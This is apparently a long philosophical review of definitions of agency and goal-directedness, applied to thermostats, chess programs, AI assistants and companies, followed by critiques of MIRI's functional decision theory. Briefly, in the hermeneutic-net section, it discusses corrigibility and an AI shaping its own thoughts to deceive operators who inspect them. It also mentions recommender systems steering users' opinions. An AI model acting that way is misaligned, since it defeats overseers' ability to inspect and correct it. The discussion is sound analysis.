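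The words "in the right way" cause trouble. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally. The encyclopedia calls such cases the most serious problem for the theory. They serve as counterexamples to it, much as Gettier's cases do to the old definition of knowledge.

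To apply the theory to machines, we need to know which things have beliefs. Most of its defenders are realists, who think a believer must have internal states with the right content and be able to reason from them. The thermostat fails this test because, although one of its parts responds to the temperature, it does not combine this information with anything else to reach a conclusion. The chess program represents positions and works out what would follow from each move, so some realists might accept it. Davidson would not have, because he thought beliefs require language. The assistant handles language fluently, but a realist would still ask whether the right internal states produce its words.

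Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can have beliefs of its own, even though it has no brain and those beliefs would have to come from its staff and procedures. Suppose three directors agree to open a factory only if demand is rising and costs are falling. The first believes both, the second believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that costs are falling. If they vote on the two questions separately, both pass two to one, and the company opens the factory, acting on a combination of beliefs that only one director holds.

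The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts instead from three ways we predict what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics. We can assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that any system really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour in this third way.

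All four cases qualify as agents to some degree under Dennett's intentional strategy. He says that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose a rook, and that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He even finds the strategy useful for lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best path to the ground. If lightning qualifies, the strategy may be too broad.

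*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. "It wanted food" covers all of these cases, but no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. A thermostat seems to fail the condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A company meets it more easily, since it may pursue profit by raising prices, cutting costs or lobbying a minister.

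The standard theory may also be too demanding, since some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can avoid this problem by reading the theory as an account of one important kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds. That seems sensible, but then analysing intentional action can't tell us whether a thermostat is an agent of some other kind.

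### Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects?

An explication can replace talk of minds with something we can test. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change how it behaves if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would probably charge more if it found out that its customers had started to care less about price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not grow if somebody widened the pipe.

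The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left 10 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its probability of finding the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

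We can now change the effects of the mouse's choice by moving the cheese or making the ice so slick that the mouse usually slips.

| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that cheese is on the right | Finds cheese if it chooses right | Finds cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the mouse has enough trials to learn about each change. If it turns right in the first and last rows and left in the other two, it adapts to the effects of its choices and counts as an agent. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do just as well in the first row but would keep turning right in the second.

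Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If we hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is. This would show that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label some variables in a causal model as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

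For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as part of the system. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that engineers train by trial and error and then freeze, because the training process would have produced a different system in a different environment, but the finished system doesn't adapt.

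Whether the chess program is an agent depends on how it gets the rules. If we changed them so that a player wins by being checkmated, a program that reads the rules before each game would start trying to get checkmated, whereas one with the rules built into its code would play as before. The assistant has fixed internal numbers, like the frozen systems, but we can tell it about a change. If a user explains that the "delete" command now saves files and the "save" command deletes them, a competent assistant will swap the two. It behaves like an agent for changes it can learn about during a conversation. The company is an agent in the same way as the firm that sets its prices.

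The definition has proved useful in an argument about safety. Some recommendation systems may push users towards extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, noticed that if engineers build the model from records of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and so change what the system recommends. By the definition, the system may then still be steering people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Carnap would have called this fruitful, though by that he mainly meant useful for forming general laws.

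### How goal-directed is a mouse?

Two of the same researchers, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped develop a very different explication. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's stance by measuring how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

This time the mouse can see where the cheese is, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We start with a range of imaginary mice that pursue cheese with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. We then choose the one that best predicts the real mouse, which here is the one that also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score a prediction, we take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A prediction that was certain and correct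 scores 0, and less confident ones score below 0. The average score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random between left and right scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

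A thermostat does very well by this measure. If it always makes the correct choice between "on" and "off", it scores 0.69 per decision, like the perfect mouse. A chess program that always found the single best move among thirty would score ln 30, or about 3.4 per move, because a random move is more likely to be wrong.

The assistant is harder to score because any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. We would have to choose some outcome beyond the text, such as whether the software it writes for a user works. The company poses a practical difficulty, because the calculation requires trying other behaviors in the same environment, and nobody can rerun the umbrella market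 with a company that sets prices at random.

The two explications disagree about the thermostat because one depends on what a system would do if circumstances changed, and the other only on how well a goal predicts what it does now. Each has a weakness that the other partly avoids. Kenton and colleagues have to label some parts of a causal model as "mechanisms", such as the mouse's decision rule and the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that essentially the same mouse can be described with or without these labels, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when the labels are included. But they admit that their own measure can give very different scores to two almost identical systems if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. Changing a system's environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to distinguish its real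 goals from things that merely correlate with them.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples involve goals that a system can't influence. In one, a black hole replaces a mouse's cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Moving at random then reaches the black hole as well as any other way of moving, so they think we can't tell a mouse that seeks black holes from one that doesn't.

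This is only a minor problem for the measure. When every choice leads to the same result, the imaginary black-hole seekers all move at random and predict the real mouse no better than guessing does. The mouse therefore scores 0 whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and in this case the mouse's behavior gives no evidence that it seeks black holes.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. MacDermott and colleagues ran into the same problem when they measured how strongly a system's behaviour seemed directed at a given goal. In their small simulated world, the system had to reach a row of goal squares without falling off a cliff. When the row was four squares long, a system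 that behaved optimally scored 18.9 for the goal they had set. It scored about 35 when they let a neural network search for the goal that best predicted its behaviour, because the system always headed for the nearest squares.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded inside such systems, because many different arrangements of numbers can serve the same goal. But these networks only sorted data points into two groups. They are far simpler than a system that plans, so the result is weak evidence about chess programs or assistants.

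Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions for agency, most of which come from earlier work in philosophy and biology: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that an observer makes before looking for agents.

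All four choices matter for the thermostat. Its boundary might include only the device on the wall, or the boiler as well. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless some principle rules out such trivial goals. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that connects temperature to output.

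Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this. If we model the icy squares but leave out the cheese, their algorithm will identify the mouse's goal as being on a particular square.

Abel and colleagues are right that we have to make such choices, but their argument gives less support to the claim that the choices are arbitrary. Their point about boundaries mainly shows that we need to say which system we mean. "Is the thermostat an agent?" and "Is the thermostat together with its designers an agent?" are different questions, and Kenton and colleagues can answer both. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the choice of frame isn't arbitrary when we enforce a speed limit, because the limit applies to speed relative to the road.

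The choice of goal is more worrying, because every system fits some goal perfectly. Dennett's standard helps here. He thinks having a belief is an objective matter, although we can discover it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. Assuming a chess program wants to win lets us predict its moves in games it has never played, while assuming a rock wants to be a rock doesn't help us predict anything new. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but leave open how to justify such a choice.

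Prediction becomes much harder when agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Companies face this problem whenever a rival cuts its prices, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This seriously limits what we can measure, but it does not show that companies lack goals.

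### Adapting an old concept to new machines

Conceptual engineers would ask what we need the word "agent" for. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, think philosophers have put too much emphasis on *improving* concepts. New technology can stop a concept from working even if nobody found fault with it before, and the engineer's task is then to keep it working. Hopster and Löhr call this conceptual adaptation.

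Their clearest example is brain death. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely after severe brain injuries had left them without significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to call these patients alive or dead, and so did not know whether surgeons could take their organs or whether switching off the ventilator would count as killing them. The new concept of brain death, along with rules for treating such patients, answered these questions. People had not needed the concept before ventilators, and introducing it did not require a better definition of "death".

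Hopster and Löhr describe AI as a case of *conceptual overlap*, because people can classify it both as an agent and as an object. The two classifications bring different social and legal norms. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's records, we might treat it as a faulty product and sue its maker, but if we think of it as an agent, we might be tempted to blame the assistant, even though it has no money to compensate the customer and may not care about being blamed.

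The difference between adaptation and improvement depends partly on what we compare the new concept with. Hopster and Löhr grant that adaptation can also be an improvement, since it leaves people better off than if they kept the old concepts in a changed world. But their distinction fits the concept of an agent well, because few people complained about that concept when nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a human being.

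Brain death also suggests how to adapt the concept. "Agent" has at least two uses: predicting behaviour from goals and deciding whom to hold responsible. Adult humans qualify for both, but a chess program qualifies only for the first, so we could call it "goal-directed" and keep "responsible agent" for those who can answer for what they do. Companies are a useful precedent because courts can fine them and enforce their contracts without first deciding whether they have minds. Courts can do this because the law lets companies own property and names people who must act for them. AI assistants have no comparable arrangements, so for now it makes more sense to hold their makers and users responsible.

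The drawback of splitting the word is that people already use "agent" for both purposes. Engineers call an assistant an "agent" when it can carry out tasks by itself, and a customer who hears this may assume it can also be held responsible.

### Benson-Tilsen's hermeneutic net

The methods described so far take one concept at a time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also worked on *Logical Induction*, doubts that this is enough for alignment. Benson-Tilsen's *A Hermeneutic Net for Agency* (2023) proposes working on all the relevant concepts together. (Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation.) The essay lists "conceptual engineering" among the alternative names for this method.

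The essay's main example is *corrigibility*. A corrigible AI system would accept that it might be flawed, perhaps even in how it corrects its flaws, and would let people correct it. To make this precise, we need to define a flaw. The obvious formal tool is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much an agent wants it. But defining a flaw as anything that lowers this score leaves out the most important flaw, which is having the wrong utility function. A better definition requires understanding what it means for an agent to try to do something other than what it should. That depends on the concepts of "trying", "self" and "agent", which also need clarifying.

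Benson-Tilsen thinks that people usually end inquiries of this kind either by giving up, because too many questions arise at once, or by quietly replacing the difficult concept with an easier one. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, someone hopes to make AI safe by making it honest. When asked how, they propose training a second program to read facts from inside the first. Honesty was attractive because an honest system would reveal everything that guides its plans, but the second program can be trained to find only facts that people already know how to check. The proposal still uses the word "honest" but no longer offers what made the idea promising. This is the change-of-subject objection again, applied to a plan for a machine.

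The proposed remedy is to develop each concept until it can be used to clarify the others. For "action", researchers would collect examples, intuitions, existing formal definitions, and sentences that rely on the concept, and look for contradictions. They would stop well before fully understanding "action", as soon as they could use it to clarify a related concept such as "decision", and return to it later.

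The sentences matter because they show how one concept constrains the definition of another. One example is "a corrigible agent doesn't optimize to deceive the operators". If optimizing means steering the world towards certain outcomes, "the world" has to include the agent's own thoughts. Otherwise an agent could shape its thoughts to deceive operators who inspect them, and the definition would not count this as optimizing.

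Benson-Tilsen does not define "agent", so the net does not settle which of the four cases are agents, but we can still see how someone using it would examine them. The thermostat is a good test for "goal", and the chess program for "plan". The company raises questions about "self", since it can replace all its staff or merge with a rival. The assistant is a test for "belief". Benson-Tilsen warns that when we imagine being in a machine's position, we may assume without noticing that its mind works like ours in other respects too. If we ask whether the assistant believes one thing or another, we may overlook the question of whether it has beliefs in the way we do.

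Benson-Tilsen calls the method untested and the first obvious thing to try. The essay argues for revising many concepts together because changing one at a time may make things worse before they get better, so people give up too soon. That can happen, but a large revision also makes it hard to tell which change helped. One commenter on the essay objected that mathematics, probability and the study of causes already have good concepts, so researchers should leave those alone and concentrate on intelligence, agency and ethics. This would make the task smaller while keeping the main idea.

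### Should anyone clarify "goal-directed optimizers"?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complains that people in his field let suggestive words such as "agent" and "objective" distort their thinking. More specifically, he finds it odd that people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what these are, and therefore decide to work on deconfusion. His remark raises the question of why anyone should clarify a phrase before having reason to think it refers to anything. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and defining it more exactly would not have helped them, because it didn't exist.

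Benson-Tilsen's essay does not mention Turner, but it contains a reply. Benson-Tilsen agrees that we should sometimes drop a concept. For example, a plan to build AI that never feels anger was not promising to begin with. But some confusions are unavoidable, because any successful approach would have to deal with them, whatever they are called. Benson-Tilsen expects a very useful AI system to choose actions by considering their consequences. Something must then determine which consequences it aims for, and researchers who refuse to talk about "wanting" or "goals" will still need to understand what determines this. If they avoid the subject, they are likely to reinvent the old concept badly.

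This reply works only if useful AI systems choose actions for their consequences in a sufficiently unified way. Someone who shares Turner's suspicion could object that this assumes what is in dispute, since an assistant might be helpful through a large collection of habits, with no single thing that determines its aims.

Kenton and colleagues' experiments are useful here because they can fail to find an agent. In one example, one thing causes a second, which causes a third, and the algorithm correctly finds no decisions or goals. Researchers could change what an assistant's actions achieve, tell it about the change, and see whether its behaviour shifts towards the same outcomes as before. If it does so across many tasks, "goal-directed" describes something real about the assistant and is worth clarifying further. If it does so on only a few scattered tasks, Turner's doubt becomes more plausible.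 Researchers can therefore start with a rough definition and use the results to decide how much more deconfusion the phrase deserves.

### The verdicts compared

Only some of these verdicts come directly from the people who proposed the definitions. Dennett discusses thermostats and chess computers, and Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and firms. The others follow from applying each approach to the remaining cases.

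| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model assistant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory, with realism about beliefs | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if it has beliefs of its own |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Yes, in a modest way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to new effects of its actions (Kenton and colleagues) | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Yes, if it can take in new rules | Yes, for changes it can learn about in a conversation | Yes |
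| Goal-directedness score (MacDermott and colleagues) | High for controlling temperature | High for winning, if it plays well | Depends on the outcome we choose | Too hard to measure in practice |
| Conceptual engineering, with two uses of "agent" | Of little use for either | Useful for prediction, not for blame | Useful for prediction, not for blame | Useful for both |
| Hermeneutic net (Benson-Tilsen) | No verdict; a test for "goal" | No verdict; a test for "plan" | No verdict; a test for "belief" | No verdict; a test for "self" |

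## What have philosophers said about MIRI's conceptual work?

Two academic philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, have criticised MIRI's work in detail, Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) and MacAskill in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Both assess only functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of how an agent should choose, and neither discusses deconfusion as a method. But they disagree with MIRI partly about method, namely how complete a theory must be before anyone can defend it and how to test a definition of rational choice.

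### How does functional decision theory work?

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) starts from Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time. The open box holds a thousand dollars, and the closed box holds a million only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

There are two established theories of what to do. In evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. If you take only the closed box, it is 99 per cent likely to be full, so taking it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. In causal decision theory, you count only what your act brings about, and taking both boxes brings you exactly $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

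Causal theorists do better in another problem. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. A follower of causal decision theory smokes, since not smoking wouldn't remove the lesion. On the usual reading, a follower of evidential decision theory won't smoke, because learning that they smoke would be bad news, so they give up a pleasure for nothing.

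Functional decision theory (FDT) is supposed to get both problems right, by taking one box and smoking. Its followers ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, supposing that the output would change everywhere it is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other to display 7,336, but it makes no sense to imagine the sum having different answers in the two places. In the same way, a predictor who models your reasoning would have made a different prediction if your reasoning had a different conclusion. The lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so the link between smoking and cancer is more like both calculators happening to be pink, where buying a green one here would not change the colour of the other.

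In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same values as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. In the smoking problem, the chance of cancer is the same for either output, so smoking is better.

Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory account of how a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) should reason about options they don't take. If your procedure in fact outputs "take one box", it does so as necessarily as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336, so to evaluate the other option you have to suppose something mathematically impossible. They call this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while a follower of FDT may have to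 suppose that their procedure has an output they can prove it doesn't have.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he then published an edited version of his report along with his reasons for thinking the theory is false.

His first reason is a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people wants one dollar to keep quiet. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already facing the blackmailer, so you can no longer choose to avoid him.

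One reader answered that a follower of FDT would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction ε of those who would refuse, and ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars. Being disposed to pay costs $1, and being disposed to refuse costs ε × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the blackmailer's reliability, but pointed out that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to imply refusing, so that someone who follows it would accept ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz admitted that this is "not much of an objection", because defenders of FDT will say that paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

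He also argues that followers of FDT can end up worse off. Suppose having children would make you miserable, but you prefer a miserable existence to none, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would probably have had none, and you would not exist. Under FDT, you should therefore have children and be miserable, while a follower of causal decision theory stays childless and happy. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, since only the follower of FDT has to choose between misery and not existing. But you exist whatever you decide, so the commenter's description of the options is right only if we already accept FDT's way of evaluating them.

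Schwarz agrees that being someone who refuses blackmail can be an advantage, but he would produce such an agent by changing what it wants. If you are proud enough to prefer bringing the blackmailer down with you over giving in, causal decision theory also implies that you should refuse. A commenter who hoped to build provably correct AI objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for pursuing them. The objection is reasonable if you want a decision theory for agents with any goals, but it doesn't show that refusing is rational for people who lack that pride.

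### Can anyone reason from an impossible supposition?

Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by papers he reads, so he did not consider any of this a reason to reject the paper. His report dealt instead with the paper's clarity, its accuracy about rival theories, and how little it explained about supposing the impossible.

Schwarz's first worry is that everything follows from a contradiction, a problem that MIRI's own researchers describe for deterministic programs. If the procedure's output were "take both boxes", the closed box would contain nothing, a million dollars and a round square. Followers of FDT also have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, which breaks the ordinary rules of probability. They also have to decide how much else to change. If the procedure had a different output in Newcomb's problem, it might also have a different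 one in some unrelated problem, and the benefits there could become a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

In comments on MacAskill's critique, the MIRI researcher Abram Demski answers the point about probability by appealing to logical induction. But he grants that logical induction has so far produced only something closer to evidential decision theory.

Schwarz doubts that FDT needs impossible suppositions. You could suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible, since some agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, imagining that you use a different procedure. They rejected it because the predictor is predicting the procedure you actually use, so you would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently. This is a problem only if you hold fixed that you follow FDT, and Schwarz found no argument in their paper for doing so.

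MacAskill calls functional decision theory (FDT) "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", because nobody can work out what it implies until someone explains the suppositions it relies on.

 

Demski replies that the vagueness was partly deliberate, since Yudkowsky and Soares meant the name to cover a family of theories. He also says he is happy to treat MacAskill's problem cases as extra requirements for a future account of these suppositions, rather than as objections to the whole project. Philosophers usually treat a theory as a claim that a counterexample can refute, whereas Demski treats FDT as a partial design that counterexamples help to specify. His method makes sense early in a project, but it also means that no single case can show that the project has failed.

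Defenders of FDT often add that causal decision theory needs impossible suppositions too, because it involves imagining a different act while the procedure that produces it stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that when he imagines you taking one box, he imagines your procedure having that output. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him to make the same point.

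### A bomb, a Scot and two calculators

MacAskill's best-known case involves two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever react to what you do.

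FDT implies that you should take the bomb. If your procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put the bomb there, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the best one.

Demski compares this to criticising a good betting strategy because it sometimes loses. Before the predictor acts, a disposition to take the right box costs you $100 almost every time, while a disposition to take the left kills you once in a trillion trillion times. The second is better unless you consider burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But unlike a gambler who has already lost a bet, the person looking at the bomb can still avoid the loss by taking the other box.

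The predictor made her prediction by simulating you, and Wei Dai, whose earlier work Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a forerunner of FDT, noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated person saw. If they saw no bomb, your response to seeing one affects only the case where the predictor made a mistake, and even a theory like FDT implies taking the right box. If they saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person would reason that the choice matters to them only if they are real, and would take the right box. Dai's own theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, which he considers a problem for a theory of human choice but not for the design of an AI system.

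MacAskill next objects that FDT usually fails to give the answer that motivated it. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't modelling your reasoning, so a follower of FDT should apparently take both boxes. Demski thinks that might be correct, but also suggests that dependence can be partial. If your choice was influenced by a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children, that tenth might have chosen differently if you had.

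Partial dependence would also help with a related objection. Suppose a series of cases runs from a mere lesion to a full predictor, each differing very slightly from the one before. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's answer from two boxes to one. Demski replies that every theory has such switching points, since a tiny change in value can make a different option best. Normally, though, the two options are almost equally good at that point. Here, a $1,000 advantage for taking both boxes could suddenly become a $979,000 advantage for taking one. If dependence came in degrees, the values could change gradually, but FDT would need an account of those degrees.

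MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system is running. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the two calculators compute different things, but if it has the opposite meaning, they compute the same thing in a different notation. Whether a predictor is running your procedure might likewise depend on how we choose to read her notes. Demski accepts that this is a serious obstacle, but thinks other people face it too, including anyone who believes that a mind depends on which computation a brain carries out. The problem remains even if others share it, and it matters more for FDT, because there a different reading can change what you should do.

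### Do richer agents choose better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct.

The critics reply that which choice does better depends on whom we compare. Among everyone who enters Newcomb's experiment, those who take one box mostly leave richer. But if we compare only people facing a full box, or only people facing an empty one, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. MacAskill adds that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in, since we would hope she didn't follow functional decision theory if people burned its followers at the stake.

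Yudkowsky and Soares exclude some decision problems as unfair. For example, a predictor could reward people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions in general. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what people choose, however they arrive at it. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist can call it unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Each side defines fairness in a way that presupposes its own answer to Newcomb's problem.

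Demski has an argument that avoids this circle. By their own standards, followers of the causal and evidential theories would often choose to use FDT in future problems if they could, while followers of FDT would choose to keep it. MacAskill can accept this, because he distinguishes what makes an act right from the best procedure to follow. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out early. On his view, we can use causal decision theory to evaluate characters as well as acts. It may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, even if cooperating is sometimes the wrong act.

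An engineer designing an AI system chooses a procedure, so they may be able to use much of MIRI's work without deciding who is right about individual acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes presenting theories like FDT as theories of commitment, which would make it easier to use the work this way. But this would also concede something to the critics, because Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as a theory of which acts are rational. A theory of commitment would leave open what someone already facing the two boxes should do.

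### The version that a journal published

Soares had more success with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which he wrote with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted it, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). The paper defends the same theory as the rejected one, but it begins with cases in which Levinstein and Soares expect readers to agree on the right choice, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

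In one case, which they take from Arif Ahmed, Death announces that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he is never wrong unless you let a truly random coin decide. The coin costs $1, and you value your life at $1,000. Buying the coin gives you an even chance of survival, worth $499 after paying for it. Without it you will certainly die. But a causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so going to at least one of the cities without the coin seems to be worth $500 or more, and the coin doesn't seem worth buying.

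Their own example adds Mount Olympus, where you can talk to the gods if you die. The climb costs $1,001 and the conversation is worth $1,501.

| Where you go | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In the first two columns, either city is at least as good as Olympus, and in the third both are better.

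So Olympus is the worst choice wherever Death is, and causal theorists have to rule it out. But Death will be wherever you go, so the only possible outcomes are those in which you and Death are in the same place. In those outcomes, Olympus is worth $500 and the cities are worth nothing. A follower of FDT therefore chooses Olympus.

The evidential theory gives the same answer, so Levinstein and Soares need a different example to argue against it. In this one, an honest predictor sends you a letter saying that she wrote because exactly one of two things is true: your house has no termites and you will pay her $1,000, or it has termites and you won't pay. Paying would therefore be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so a follower of the evidential theory pays. But paying wouldn't affect whether the house has termites, so followers of the causal theory and of FDT keep their money.

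Levinstein and Soares leave the same gap as the rejected paper but describe it differently. They say there is no full theory of impossible suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to count, and that FDT needs a more developed theory to succeed. They also accept a version of MacAskill's point about Scots, agreeing that a follower of FDT takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at eye colour. A manuscript of their paper begins with the claim that both older theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal".

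Schwarz had said that the earlier paper failed mainly because of its presentation, not because its authors were outsiders. The journal later published a defence of the same idea with the same part missing, which supports him but doesn't show that philosophers have come to believe the theory. In later work they have at least treated it as one of the available positions. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, say that Newcomb's problem can't show what is wrong with evidential decision theory, since other theories, including FDT, agree with it about that problem. But Levinstein also co-wrote the defence that the journal published, so this is weak evidence of wider interest.

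### Should the community ignore professional philosophy?

Philosophers have also commented on LessWrong, where much of this work appeared. The user djc, writing as a professional philosopher in a comment on Muehlhauser's *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), said it was "perfectly healthy" for people on the site to mostly ignore the profession. Another reader guessed from the initials that this was David Chalmers, but called the evidence "far from conclusive". Suspended Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, attributes the comment to Chalmers without qualification and says it came from a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

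The commenter also wanted the forum's good ideas to reach philosophers. They named friendly AI and the decision theories that preceded FDT as the forum's two main contributions, and said that very smart colleagues had not taken the decision theory seriously, partly because nobody had stated it clearly. Years later, Schwarz made the same complaint about the clarity of a paper written to address this problem.

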